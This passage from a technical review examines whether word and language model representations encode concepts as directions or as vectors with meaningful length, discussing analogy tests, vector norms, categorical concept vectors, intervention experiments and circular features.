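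Even for inflection, a cosine of 0.295 corresponds to an angle of about 73 degrees. *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies* (Fournier and Dunbar, 2021) therefore describes the differences as closer to orthogonal than to parallel. But they are more parallel than the differences between mismatched pairs, and that comparison is the one that matters for whether a relation has a direction.

In relations that express facts about the world, shuffling hardly lowers the concentration. Pairing the first words of one such relation with the second words of another raises it to 0.260. Most of the parallelism in these relations therefore comes from the separation between classes of words. This also explains why they get higher analogy scores than word-formation relations but lower pairing consistency.

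The new measures also change the ranking of embeddings. Numberbatch, which adds external knowledge about words, has the highest pairing consistency for inflection, 0.924, but its analogy accuracy there is 36%, about half that of skip-gram.

Pairing consistency still depends on how close the paired words are. The average difference is always the average capital minus the average country, so shuffling the pairs changes only how individual differences deviate from it. *Beijing* minus *France* includes everything that separates China from France, so it is usually longer than *Paris* minus *France*, and the average difference makes up a smaller part of it.

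This could account for most of the effect of shuffling. For inflection, the concentration would fall from 0.295 to about 0.111 if the shuffled differences were 1.6 times as long as the true ones. Word vectors of length 1 would produce that ratio if the cosine between the two words were 0.65 in true pairs and 0.1 in shuffled pairs. Fournier and colleagues did find higher pairing consistency in relations whose paired words were more similar.

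A high score thus reflects both a consistent separation between two classes and a close resemblance between partners in other respects. A plural direction should show this pattern, since *cats* should differ from *cat* in number and little else. For capitals, the shared direction represents being a capital city instead of a country, but it doesn't represent "capital of" on its own, because closeness determines which city belongs to which country.

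By these measures, grammatical contrasts such as number, tense and degree of comparison have directions, though each word pair also differs in many other ways. Word-formation relations have weaker directions, which analogy tests largely missed, with scores of around 10%. Relations such as country and capital have a direction mainly in the sense that countries as a group lie apart from capitals as a group. Dictionary relations have almost no shared direction on average, and synonyms can't have one.

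Gender is harder to judge because BATS averages its score with those for facts about the world. It probably has a direction, since adding Park and colleagues' gender vector in LLaMA-2 shifted the output from *king* toward *queen*. This is better evidence than the famous analogy "*man* is to *woman* as *king* is to *queen*", which works only if the solver isn't allowed to answer *king*.

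## What the length of a word vector records

Analogy solvers usually scale every word vector to length 1 before comparing them. If length records part of a word's meaning, this scaling discards it. Turney and Pantel (2010), in *From Frequency to Meaning*, give the traditional reason for ignoring length. If a word's vector lists how often each neighbour appears near it, a common word has a long vector and a rare word has a short one, even if the two are synonyms. Cosine similarity removes this difference in length.

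The argument is sound for raw counts, where a word that occurs ten times as often has a vector about ten times as long. Trained vectors don't follow this pattern, and in word2vec some of the most common words have the shortest vectors.

### Length as frequency

In the random-walk model, log p(w) equals |v_w|²/2d minus a constant for trained vectors, so more frequent words have longer vectors. If Ma is right that a vector's norm determines the word's frequency and its orientation determines the word's "meaning", scaling vectors to length 1 is harmless, because it removes only the frequency, which we can find by counting.

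Arora and colleagues tested the law on their Wikipedia vectors and found a correlation of 0.75 between squared length and log frequency, so frequency accounts for about 56% of the variation in squared length. The relationship was stronger among common words, perhaps because their counts get more weight in training. It was much weaker in other kinds of embedding, possibly because their additional free parameters let the vectors encode other properties.

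They see the 0.75 as strong support for the law, but the squared-norm objective forces common words to have long vectors, so training could produce much of the correlation even if the random walk were wrong. The correlation also doesn't test whether the slope is right. In the units of the fitted vectors, squared length should rise by log 2, or about 0.69, each time frequency doubles.

The law also wrongly implies that the most common words have the most distinctive neighbours, because in the random-walk model a longer vector moves all of a word's PMIs further from zero. *The* is very common, but it occurs near almost every word about as often as chance predicts. Length alone can't represent both facts, so an embedding that captures both must record frequency somewhere other than in the length.

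### Length as specificity

In *Measuring Word Significance using Distributed Representations of Words*, Schakel and Wilson (2015) trained skip-gram vectors on the titles and abstracts of about 29,000 physics papers. The table shows some of their results.

| Word | Occurrences | Vector length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *june* | 73 | 5.95 |
| *inflation* | 571 | 4.64 |
| *may* | 2,229 | 2.23 |
| *holes* | 2,465 | 3.41 |
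| *theory* | 27,702 | 1.90 |
| *the* | 257,866 | 1.49 |

*May* and *holes* are about equally common, but *holes* appears mostly in "black holes", while *may* is usually an auxiliary verb and can appear in any sentence. The other months occur mainly in notes about the school or conference where someone presented a paper. The vectors for these months get longer with frequency, from 3.83 for a month with 11 occurrences to 5.95 for June. Over the whole vocabulary, vector length rises with frequency up to about 30 occurrences and then falls.

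Schakel and Wilson attribute the fall to averaging. Each occurrence of a word pulls its vector toward the current context, so a word used in many different contexts ends up with a kind of weighted average, which is short because the directions differ. Arora and colleagues later proposed a similar account for the senses of ambiguous words.

In ordinary text, common words also tend to have more varied contexts, which makes it hard to separate the effects of frequency and context on vector length. For *Controlled Experiments for Word Embeddings* (2015), Wilson and Schakel therefore edited 482 million words of Wikipedia and trained CBOW vectors on the result. To vary frequency alone, they replaced each occurrence of a word such as *squad* with a randomly chosen artificial word. The first artificial word got about half of the occurrences, the second a quarter, and so on. Because the assignment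 was random, all of them had roughly the same contexts. Vector length rose more or less linearly with frequency for each of the nine words they tested.

The exception was a meaningless word they scattered at random through the corpus. Its vector had a length of about 2.5 at every frequency high enough for its direction to settle during training.

In a second experiment, Wilson and Schakel held frequency constant and varied the contexts. They replaced each of eight words with seven equally common artificial ones. The first occurred only in the original word's contexts, the last only in random places, and the others in mixtures of the two. Length fell roughly linearly as the share of random places grew. The direction changed only moderately until that share reached 100%, when the vector became almost perpendicular to the original. Scaling these vectors to length 1 would therefore hide much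 of the difference between a word with a distinctive use and one that also appears in random places.

Direction also varies with frequency, so neither half of Ma's summary holds for word2vec. In the first experiment, the artificial words made from a single original word gradually changed direction as they became rarer. Wilson and Schakel also cite work by Tobias Schnabel and colleagues, who could distinguish very rare words from all others using only the direction of their CBOW vectors.

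Oyama, Yokoi and Shimodaira (2022), in *Norm of Word Embedding Encodes Information Gain*, give a precise account of what length measures in skip-gram. They compare the neighbours of a word w with the corpus as a whole, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(w) = Σ p(w' | w) · log [ p(w' | w) / p(w') ]

The sum is over all possible neighbours w'. The logarithm is the PMI of w and w', so KL(w) is the average PMI of w with the neighbours it actually has. In a corpus of 17 million words, KL(w) was 0.04 for *the* and 10.24 for *stenella*, a genus of dolphins.

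The link to length comes from skip-gram's formula for neighbours, in which p(w' | w) depends on the exponential of an inner product. Let u₀ be the vector that would predict the ordinary word frequencies of the corpus. A word with this vector reveals nothing about its neighbours, so its KL divergence is zero, the lowest possible value. Near a minimum, a smooth function grows with the square of the distance, which gives

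2 KL(w) ≈ (u_w − u₀)ᵀ G (u_w − u₀)

where u_w is the word's vector and G is the covariance matrix of the neighbour vectors. The right-hand side is a squared length, but one measured from u₀ instead of from the origin, and with more weight on directions in which the neighbour vectors vary more.

Oyama and colleagues found that squared length tracks KL(w) well even without these corrections. Among the 1,820 words with more than 1,000 occurrences, a linear fit on KL(w) explained 83% of the variation in squared length, while log frequency explained only about 40%. With the corrections, the theory predicts a slope of 1. The measured slope was 0.91 when they estimated u₀ from *the*, *of* and *and*, but 1.38 when they used the mean vector, so the approximation is good but not exact.

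Rare words look distinctive partly because they have few recorded neighbours. A word that occurs ten times has only about 200 (ten on each side of each occurrence), and these would differ a lot from the corpus as a whole even if the text were randomly shuffled. To correct for this, Oyama and colleagues measured each word's KL divergence in ten shuffled copies of the corpus and subtracted the average from its value in the real corpus. Retraining the vectors on every copy would have taken too long, so for vector length they subtracted the third percentile of squared length among words of similar frequency.

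They then used both measures to distinguish proper nouns from verbs, and to pick the more general word in pairs such as *cat* and *munchkin* by choosing the word with the lower value. The first score in the table is the probability that a random proper noun has a higher value than a random verb, and the second is average accuracy on the pairs. Guessing would score 0.5 and 50%.

| Measure | Proper nouns against verbs | More general word |
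| --- | --- | --- |
| KL divergence | 0.651 | 57.2% |
| Squared length | 0.656 | 59.5% |
| KL divergence, corrected | 0.826 | 64.4% |
| Squared length, corrected | 0.842 | 68.8% |

For the second task, they gave equal weight to pairs in which the general word is more common and pairs in which it is rarer, so always choosing the more common word would also score exactly 50%. Corrected length therefore contains information about generality that frequency doesn't, although 68.8% is a modest score. Generality seems to be part of a word's meaning, so scaling skip-gram vectors to length 1 discards some meaning, though it may still be the right choice for finding synonyms.

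### A conflict within the random-walk theory

The second reading of the hypothesis holds only if the length of a word's vector behaves in a particular way when the word has several senses. Arora and colleagues have two results that predict this length, the frequency law and the averaging of senses. They say averaging holds in the original random-walk model as well as in the Gaussian version, so both results should apply to the same vectors. Their papers don't compare the two predictions, but a short calculation shows that they conflict.

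Take two equally common senses whose vectors v₁ and v₂ are at right angles, each with squared length 4d. Averaging predicts the vector ½v₁ + ½v₂ for the merged word, with squared length

¼ · 4d + ¼ · 4d = 2d

The frequency law gives a different answer. Each sense has log p = 4d/2d − log Z = 2 − log Z. The merged word is twice as common, so its log p is 2 + log 2 − log Z, and its squared length must be

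2d · (2 + log 2) ≈ 5.4d

If the merged word's vector were the average of v₁ and v₂, its predicted frequency would be less than a fifth of the true frequency. With the sum v₁ + v₂, which has squared length 8d, the prediction would be 3.7 times the true frequency. To match the true frequency with equal weights, each weight would have to be about 0.82.

Part of this conflict would remain even if no word were ambiguous. Suppose we split the occurrences of *cat* at random between two artificial words. Both have the same contexts as *cat*, so the averaging theory gives all three words the same vector. But under the frequency law, the squared length of the vector for *cat* must be 1.4d greater than that of either artificial word, because *cat* is twice as common as each.

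The conflict arises because both results assume the model's rule for producing words, which can't hold for the merged word if it holds for the separate senses. No vector v can make exp(⟨c, v⟩) equal to the sum of the two senses' exponentials for every topic c. For a topic at right angles to both senses, each exponential is 1, so the sum is 2, and it is also 2 for the opposite topic, −c. But exp(⟨c, v⟩) and exp(⟨−c, v⟩) always multiply to 1, so they can't both be 2. Neither formula is therefore guaranteed to give the length that training produces for the merged word.

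### What a constant for each word changes

GloVe adds a constant for each word, often called a bias, to the inner product. The corresponding rule in the topic model makes the probability of w proportional to exp(⟨c, v_w⟩ + b_w). Write x₁ and x₂ for the inner products of c with the two sense vectors, and δ for half their difference. If both senses start with a constant of zero, the merged word needs the exponent

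log(e^x₁ + e^x₂) = (x₁ + x₂)/2 + log(e^δ + e^(−δ))

This equation is exact. The first term on the right is the inner product of c with the average vector, ½v₁ + ½v₂, and the second term is the part that the average leaves out.

If the vectors are short, δ is near zero and the second term is close to log 2 in every topic. A constant of log 2 can then replace that term, and the average vector is almost exactly right. For example, if x₁ is 0.3 and x₂ is 0, the second term is 0.704 instead of 0.693, an error of about 1% in the probability. For short vectors with unequal frequencies, the same approximation gives each sense a weight equal to its share of the uses, as in the 2018 theorem. For the randomly split *cat*, x₁ and x₂ are always equal, so the constant removes the conflict completely, however long the vectors are.

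With longer vectors, the second term depends on the topic. If x₁ is 3 and x₂ is 0, the term is 1.55, and replacing it with a constant log 2 makes the merged word 2.4 times too rare in that topic. Such differences are ordinary for senses of squared length 4d, whose inner products with a random topic are typically about 2 in size. For senses of this length, a larger constant of 1.69 (log 2 for the doubled count plus 1 for the merged word's shorter vector) would correct the word's overall frequency, but it would make the word too common in topics unrelated to either sense.

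The second term has the same value for a topic and its opposite, so no vector can reproduce it. If every topic had equal weight, a least-squares fit to the exponent would therefore still give the average of the vectors for two equally common senses, plus a constant. GloVe gives more weight to frequent pairs, which mostly come from topics where the word is likely, and this may push the two senses' weights above one half.

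### What the merged words can show

In their published test with merged words, Arora and colleagues reported relative errors too large for their cosines, so the trained and predicted vectors can't all be equally long. The averages are enough to show this. If each trained vector were as long as its prediction, every word's error would be exactly 2 − 2cos, and the average error would be 2 minus twice the average cosine, however much the cosines varied.

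They aren't enough to tell us whether the trained vectors are about a quarter longer than predicted or much shorter. The frequency law suggests they are longer. For two equally common senses with the squared-norm embedding's average squared length of about 5, it implies a merged vector 51% longer than the average of the senses. For two senses with a nine-to-one frequency ratio and the same average squared length, the merged vector is 12% longer. A typical excess of 25% would fall between these figures.

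But a few unusual words could produce the same averages. GloVe's average would be the same if nine in ten merged words had exactly the predicted length and the rest were about twice as long. With ten pairs, the error is above the value for equal lengths by 0.11 for GloVe and 0.12 for squared-norm vectors, although only GloVe has a constant for each word. The squared-norm vectors' missing constant is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. With 1,000 pairs, the excess is larger for GloVe (0.14 against 0.07), and with 30,000 pairs it is larger for the squared-norm vectors (0.17 against 0.05).

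For word2vec vectors, the reported errors of 0.20 to 0.32 are only slightly above the 0.16 to 0.28 that equal lengths would give. This is weaker evidence that the lengths match, because Arora and colleagues first aligned the newly trained vectors with the old ones using a fitted linear map, which can change lengths.

Ma's slides give another result, for two random words of which one is about 100 times as common as the other. The merged vector was close to "something like" 0.8 times the common word's vector plus 0.2 times the rare word's. These weights sum to 1, as in an average, but an average weighted by frequency would give the rare word a weight of only about 0.01. The frequency law doesn't fit well either. It requires the merged vector to be at least as long as the common word's, but these weights make it roughly a fifth shorter if the two words' vectors are at right angles.

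Wilson and Schakel's experiment with random contexts may be the best available evidence on averaging, although they designed it for another purpose. Each artificial word in effect merges a real word with a meaningless one, in known proportions and at a fixed frequency. If each word's weight in the average equals its share of the mixture, the vector's length should fall almost linearly as the meaningless share grows, because the meaningless word's vector is short. Wilson and Schakel observed roughly this decline.

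A vector that followed the PMIs would shorten more slowly at first. A neighbour whose PMI with the real word is 3 would still have a PMI of 2.4 with an equal mixture of the word and noise, so the vector would keep about 80% of its length in that direction instead of 50%. The result therefore supports the view that CBOW weights each sense by its share of the occurrences, at least when one of the two senses is pure noise.

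The frequency experiment, however, contradicts the averaging theorem's assumption that words with the same contexts have the same vector, whatever their frequency. Wilson and Schakel's artificial words had nearly the same contexts, but the more common ones had longer vectors. Unfinished training may explain part of this difference, since word vectors start out very short and rare words get fewer adjustments. Whatever the cause, a merged word is more common than either of its senses, so in CBOW its vector could be longer than the average of the sense vectors even if both point in the same direction.

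## Directions or vectors with magnitude in language models

The theory of the causal inner product gives male⇒female a direction in a language model but does not specify its length. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) extends the theory to concepts that have both a direction and a length, such as whether the next word is about an animal.

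### Concepts without an opposite

Male⇒female is a contrast between two values, and pairs such as *king* and *queen* differ in gender and little else. There are no such pairs for "is an animal", which Park and colleagues call a binary feature, because no word is just like *dog* except for not being an animal.

As with gender, adding a feature's vector to the context must make the feature more likely in the output and not affect unrelated choices. A feature's vector must also not favor some words that have the feature over others. Adding the animal vector should make both *dog* and *parrot* more likely compared with *oak*, but it shouldn't make *dog* more likely compared with *parrot*. If it did, the vector would represent a blend of "animal" and "mammal".

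This condition leads to a length. Let g(y) be the unembedding vector of a word y, in coordinates where the causal inner product is the ordinary one, and let ℓ be a vector of length 1 in the animal direction. Adding ℓ to the context changes the log ratio of two words' probabilities by ℓ · (g(y₁) − g(y₀)). For two animals the change must be zero, so ℓ · g(y) has the same value for every animal. By the same argument it has a single value for all other words, and the value for animals must be higher. Subtracting one fixed vector from every g(y) doesn't affect the probabilities, so we can set the lower value to zero:

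ℓ · g(y) = b if y is an animal, and 0 if it isn't

Park and colleagues use b as the length of the animal vector. A contrast doesn't have a set length, because the gap can vary from pair to pair. Park and colleagues expect words in a trained model to be close to the two values, but not to satisfy the equation exactly.

When features have lengths as well as directions, they can be added and subtracted. Suppose the vectors are (2, 0) for animal, (2, 2) for mammal and (2, −2) for bird, with mammal words at (2, 2), bird words at (2, −2) and all other words at the origin. The contrast mammal⇒bird is then (2, −2) − (2, 2) = (0, −4), which is at right angles to animal. The step from animal to mammal, (0, 2), is also at right angles to animal. Park and colleagues prove that this holds for any category and subcategory whose features have exact vectors. The right angle depends on the lengths. If we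 rescale both vectors to length 1, mammal becomes (0.71, 0.71) and animal becomes (1, 0), so the step between them is (−0.29, 0.71), which is not at right angles to animal.

A concept with several values, such as {mammal, bird, fish, reptile}, is represented as a polytope, a shape with flat sides. Its corners are the vectors of the values, and it contains all their weighted averages. Two values give a line segment, three give a triangle and four give a tetrahedron. The line between the senses of *bank* is constructed in the same way, except that here the words should cluster at the corners instead of lying in between.

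### What the length depends on

The value of b has less to do with meaning than one might expect. Park and colleagues estimate the right coordinates by whitening, which rescales the unembedding vectors so that their variance over the vocabulary is 1 in every direction. If a share p of the vocabulary are animals and ℓ · g(y) takes only the values b and 0, its variance is b²p(1 − p). Setting this to 1 gives

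b = 1/√(p(1 − p))

In Gemma-2B's vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, a feature shared by 50 tokens would have a length of about 72, and one shared by 5,000 tokens would have a length of about 7. The length of an exact feature therefore depends only on how many tokens have the attribute. Real features are approximate, so tokens also vary within each group, and the formula gives an upper limit on the length.

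This is still a definite unit, which the second reading of the hypothesis needs. But it is a count of vocabulary entries, whereas the weight of a word sense was supposed to reflect how often people use the word in that sense.

### Tests on WordNet

Park and colleagues took their categories from WordNet, which arranges words in a hierarchy, and kept those with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary. This left 593 noun and 364 verb categories. For each one, they estimated the vector from 70% of the words and projected the remaining 30% onto it. The theory predicts that these projections, in units of the vector's length, are 1 for the held-out words and 0 for random words. The averages for nouns were close to both predictions, and the results for LLaMA-3-8B were largely similar.

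They also added contrast vectors, scaled to length 1, to the context. The table shows how much this changed the log ratio of the probabilities of two words, one from each side of the contrast. The last column gives the change for a contrast within a subcategory, where the theory predicts no change. Each entry gives the mean and standard deviation over word pairs.

| Contrast added | Change for that contrast | Contrast within a subcategory | Change |
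| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| plant⇒animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | mammal⇒reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| fluid⇒solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | crystal⇒food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| scientist⇒contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | athlete⇒player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

A change of 5.13 makes an animal word about 170 times as likely relative to a plant word. The average change between mammals and reptiles is almost zero, as predicted, but the theorem requires zero for every pair. A change of one standard deviation multiplies or divides a mammal's probability relative to a reptile's by 3.4. The animal vector therefore leaves the average balance between mammals and reptiles nearly unchanged, but it changes the relative probabilities of words within each group.

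Another result fits the theory less well than Park and colleagues suggest. They found that vectors for related categories have high cosines, as they expected, because the mammal and bird vectors, for example, both contain the animal vector. But if the mammal and bird features were exact, their cosine would be about zero, as it is for (2, 2) and (2, −2) in the example above, because whitening makes the bird vector proportional to the average bird word, and every bird word would have an inner product of zero with the mammal vector. The high cosines suggest that bird words count as partly mammal, which makes sense for word vectors that reflect similarity of use but isn't what the theorem describes.

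### Nonsense categories

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, reran Park and colleagues' code on five lists of about a hundred unrelated words each, which shouldn't have any special geometry. One list begins with *toaster*, *penguin* and *jelly*. In the plots, these nonsense categories showed the same right angles as the animal categories and formed the same kind of polytope. Real animal categories also formed this kind of polytope when the unembedding vectors came from an untrained model.

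Their explanation is easiest to follow when the vectors have at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has words. Whitening can then put all the words at right angles to one another. For example, if the vocabulary is six letters and *a*, *b* and *c* are called "bleggs", the blegg vector is the average of the three, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0, 0). A made-up subcategory, "lant", whose only member is *a*, has the vector (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). The step from blegg to lant is (2/3, −1/3, −1/3, 0, 0, 0), and its inner product with blegg is 2/9 − 1/9 − 1/9 = 0, so the theorem about subcategories holds even for these invented categories.

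Gemma-2B has only 2,048 dimensions for its 256,000 tokens, so whitening can't make all the token vectors exactly perpendicular. But two random directions in that many dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so the made-up theorem still nearly holds. The polytopes are even less surprising, because any four points not in one plane are the corners of a tetrahedron.

Golechha and colleagues also object that words for joy have a projection of about zero on the sadness vector, although opposites should point in opposite directions. This objection is weaker, because Park and colleagues' definition gives zero to every word without the attribute, so *bliss* should score the same on sadness as *cactus*. The opposition would appear in the contrast joy⇒sadness, which is the difference between the two feature vectors.

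In one of several controls for the effect of high dimension, Park and colleagues replaced the parent category with a random one, and the cosine between the parent and the step from parent to child moved far from zero. Lee and colleagues point out that this had to happen. If the vectors m for mammal and r for a random category are at right angles, the inner product of r with the step m − r is −|r|², which can't be zero. If the vectors also have equal length, the cosine is −0.71, whatever the categories mean.

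In another control, Park and colleagues shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words, which made every WordNet category meaningless. The right angles remained, as Golechha and colleagues would predict. They disappeared only when Park and colleagues estimated each category's vector from its own random 70% of the words, so that the sampled animals no longer included all the sampled mammals. The cosine then fell to about −0.2 with the shuffled vectors but stayed near zero with the real ones.

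A rough calculation gives the same −0.2 for unrelated word vectors if the parent category has two to three times as many words as the child. The real vectors don't give this value because animals missing from the sample still resemble the animals in it. This control therefore tests much the same thing as the projections of held-out words, which also fell to about zero after shuffling because the vectors of unrelated words don't help predict one another.

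The objection therefore rules out the right angles and polytopes as evidence, but it does not affect the finding that words in a real category share a component. That finding is much closer to what researchers already knew from word embeddings.

### Changing direction and length separately

Park and colleagues studied the lengths of concept vectors at the final layer. To test whether the length of a model's internal state also matters in the middle layers, Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, changed the state's direction and length separately and measured the damage.

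To make the comparison fair, they moved the state h by the same distance δ in both cases. To change the length, they multiplied h by 1 + δ/|h| or 1 − δ/|h|, chosen at random. To change the direction, they rotated h toward a random perpendicular direction by the angle θ for which

cos θ = 1 − δ²/(2|h|²)

For a state of length 20 and δ = 5, the first method changes the length to 25 or 15, and the second rotates the state by about 14 degrees. These changes were applied at every word position in layers 8 to 15 of Pythia-410M, a 24-layer language model, and each experiment was repeated with five random seeds.

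They measured damage by the rise in the model's loss (the average negative log probability of the correct next token) on 281 Wikipedia sentences, and by its accuracy on 200 pairs such as "The dogs run" and "The dogs runs", where the model should give the grammatical sentence the higher probability. The unmodified model had a loss of 4.11 and an accuracy of 89.5%, compared with 50% for guessing.

| δ | Added loss, length changed | Added loss, direction changed | Accuracy, length changed | Accuracy, direction changed |
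| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.70 | 3.76 | 69.1% | 87.9% |
| 10 | 3.26 | 7.06 | 56.0% | 77.1% |
| 15 | 4.60 | 7.72 | 53.5% | 67.4% |

Changing the direction raised the loss much more than changing the length did, by a factor of about 43 at δ = 1, but changing the length harmed grammar more. Vardhan and Teja conclude that direction and length have partly separate functions in this kind of model.

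The result for the loss is strong but not quite as clean as the matched distances suggest, because the changes accumulate over eight layers. For δ = 5, the state at layer 15 was off by 35.9 after rotations and by 12.7 after changes of length. Vardhan and Teja acknowledge this and treat the faster growth of directional errors as a finding in itself.

The grammar result is harder to interpret. A rotation at δ = 5 makes the correct next token about 40 times less likely on average, yet the model still gets the verb right almost as often as before. If the states were scaled up for one sentence of a pair and down for the other, which is worth checking, the comparison partly measures which kind of scaling lowers probabilities more.

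Vardhan and Teja offer an explanation based on sentence structure. Words deeper in a sentence's grammatical tree tend to have longer vectors, and changing the lengths reduced this correlation from 0.142 to 0.036. But a correlation of 0.142 explains only 2% of the variation, and randomly changing lengths would weaken any correlation with length. They also trained probes to identify a word's part of speech. A probe given only the direction was right 81.6% of the time, compared with 82.3% for the whole vector and 29.7% for the length alone.

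### What layer normalisation removes

Before each step of computation, a model like Pythia applies layer normalisation to the state. It subtracts the mean of the entries, divides by their standard deviation and multiplies each entry by a learned number. Doubling the state h doubles both its mean and its standard deviation, so h and 2h give the same result, and the length of the state doesn't affect the next step.

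Length still has an effect because the model adds each layer's output to the original state, not to the normalised one. Suppose the state has length 20 and a layer adds a vector of length 5 at right angles to it. The direction then turns by 14 degrees. If we first shrink the state to length 15, the layer receives the same normalised input and adds the same vector, but the direction turns by 18 degrees. The state's length therefore determines how much weight earlier content has relative to what later layers add. The damage that Vardhan and Teja did by changing lengths must have reached later layers at least partly as changes of direction.

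Their repair experiments are compatible with this. They ran the disturbed model again but replaced some of its intermediate results with those from an undisturbed run. Restoring the outputs of layer normalisation undid 29.9% of the loss damage from changes of length and 13.7% of the damage from rotations. Restoring the outputs of attention, which transfers information between words, undid 15.2% of the damage from changes of length and 28.4% of the damage from rotations. For each kind of damage, the more effective repair left about 70% in place.

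Layer normalisation removes the overall length of a state but keeps the relative lengths of the vectors that add up to it. If a state is 3 times an animal vector plus 1 times a plural vector, doubling the whole sum changes nothing for the next layer, but doubling only the animal part turns the state toward the animal vector. A model can therefore use the magnitude of one concept relative to the others, because it affects the state's direction.

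The pattern didn't hold in every model. In Pythia-1.4B, the ratio of loss damage from rotations to loss damage from changes of length was larger than in the smaller model. Rotations also did more damage in OPT-1.3B, which is from another family, but restoring attention helped more with changes of length. In TinyLlama-1.1B, changes of length did about five times as much damage as rotations when δ was small.

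Vardhan and Teja suspect that TinyLlama differs because it uses RMSNorm, which divides by the root mean square of the entries without subtracting their mean. This seems doubtful, since RMSNorm removes overall length as completely as layer normalisation does. TinyLlama may instead differ because its states are short. Shrinking a short state by a fixed amount could nearly erase it, whereas a rotation keeps its length. Reporting δ as a fraction of each model's typical state length would help test this explanation.

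### Position stored by scale

Older recurrent networks don't have to normalise their state, so they can use scale in ways that a normalised model can't. Lee and colleagues cite 2024 work by Róbert Csordás and colleagues on GRUs, a type of recurrent network. When these networks stored a sequence of tokens, they represented each token's position by a scale rather than a direction. Lee and colleagues call this an onion representation because the possible states form layers around a centre.

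The number 352 similarly stores three digits on a single line, and each digit's position determines whether it counts hundreds, tens or units. You can recover the digits by taking off the hundreds first and then the tens. But no linear formula gives the middle digit, since 352 and 452 have the same middle digit while 352 and 362 don't. If concepts were always directions, each position would need its own direction, but this code uses the same direction at different magnitudes.

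The example is a clear exception to the claim that networks always store information in directions. But it doesn't support the idea that a concept has a natural length, because the scale identifies a token's position in the sequence, and the token itself can appear at any scale.

### Changes of meaning as rotations

Many modern sentence embedding models produce vectors of constant length, which all lie on a sphere. Adding a fixed vector to a point on a sphere usually moves it off the surface. *Mapping Semantic & Syntactic Relationships with Geometric Rotation* (Freenor and Alvarez, 2025) therefore models changes of meaning as rotations.

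The method starts from pairs of sentences, such as a statement and its negation. For each pair, it finds the shortest path along the sphere from the first sentence's embedding to the second's, and represents that path as an arrow tangent to the sphere at the starting point. It then rotates each pair to move every starting point to the same place, which makes the arrows comparable, and averages them. To negate a new sentence, it rotates the average arrow back to that sentence's embedding and follows it along the sphere.

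They tested negation, conditionals ("if…") and politeness in seven languages and three embedding models. The cosine between the predicted and actual sentence vectors averaged 0.79 for negation, 0.78 for conditionals and 0.76 for politeness. These averages include cases where they learned the arrow in one language and applied it in another.

The rotations barely outperform a simpler method that adds the average difference vector and keeps the result on the sphere. On one set of English sentence pairs, both methods scored 0.97. On another, the rotations scored 0.84 and the simpler method 0.83. Across languages, the rotations scored 0.74–0.89 and the simpler method 0.72–0.91. The scores should be close because a rotation that moves one point on a sphere to another need only act in two of about a thousand dimensions, which leaves most of each vector unchanged.

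The scores also need a baseline that neither comparison method provides: the cosine between the two original sentences. "The dog is asleep" and "The dog isn't asleep" probably have similar vectors already, so a high score may only reflect that similarity, as it could in analogy tests.

Because all the sentence vectors have the same length, these experiments can't test whether length carries meaning. But the average change has both a direction and a distance along the sphere, so it's closer to a vector with a magnitude than to a pure direction.

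### Days of the week on a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found concepts that no single direction can represent. To find them, they grouped the directions of a sparse autoencoder into clusters with high cosine similarity. In GPT-2, some clusters spanned a plane in which the days of the week lay in order on a circle. The months of the year and the years of the twentieth century also lay in order on circles.

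A plane could just hold two separate features, so two dimensions alone aren't remarkable. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if rotating and shifting it can split it into parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. Latitude and longitude might be an example of independent parts, and dog breeds an example of parts that never occur together. The circles of days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th, respectively, out of 1,000 clusters on a combined score for irreducibility.

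A circle is a convenient way to store weekdays because adding days then means rotating around it. Three days after Saturday is three sevenths of a full turn, which gives Tuesday without a special rule for the end of the week. To see whether models use the circle, Engels and colleagues gave them questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29. On 144 similar questions about months, Mistral answered 125 correctly and Llama answered 143. GPT-2 failed at both tasks, although its representations also contain the circles.

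They then replaced a model's position on the circle with the position for another day and set the rest of the state to its average over all questions. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire state with one from a question about the other day. They also tried points inside and outside the circle, and the answer in Mistral 7B depended mainly on the angle. Mistral also placed times between two days at points between those days on the circle, with "very late on Monday" shifted toward Tuesday.

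The strongest direction in these clusters measured what Engels and colleagues call intensity. The circle grew as intensity increased, so the full shape is closer to a cone. A point's direction then gives the day, and its distance from the centre gives how strongly the day is present, which fits the first reading of the linear representation hypothesis.

### Strong and weak versions

Lee and colleagues credit Smith (2024) with distinguishing the strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are linear, from the weak version, that some are. The circle is a counterexample to the strong version if a linear feature has to lie along a single line. But Engels and colleagues accept that their features are linear in another sense, because each lies in a low-dimensional subspace.

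Chris Olah, a co-author of *Toy Models of Superposition*, argued in a 2024 note for defining linearity by addition and scaling. By this definition, a representation is linear if features combine by adding their vectors and a feature's vector is longer when the feature is more strongly present. A feature can then have several dimensions. For example, a model can represent Wednesday as a point on a circle and a stronger Wednesday as a point further out in the same direction, and still add a vector for "evening". The GRU's onion code doesn't meet this definition because a token's scale encodes its position in the sequence instead of its strength.

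In Olah's definition, length represents how much of a feature is present in a particular input. The definition doesn't determine whether the feature has a length apart from any input, because we can choose any units for that amount.

The weak version is impossible to refute and hard to generalise from. Lee and colleagues point out that evidence for one feature doesn't carry over to another with the same name. For example, gender in *king* and *queen* isn't the same feature as gender bias in a sentence about a nurse. Results for one model also may not hold for its successor.

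### Claims that can fail

Lee and colleagues' definition requires a measure of error and a tolerance, as well as a model, location, feature and data. It counts a feature as linearly represented if some formula Wh + b, applied to the state h, recovers the feature with an average error within the tolerance.

How well a linear probe works can depend on which feature it is trained to identify. When researchers trained linear probes on a model that had learned to play the board game Othello, the probes identified black and white pieces with an accuracy of only 62–75%. On the same model and positions, linear probes trained to distinguish the current player's pieces from the opponent's reached 99%.

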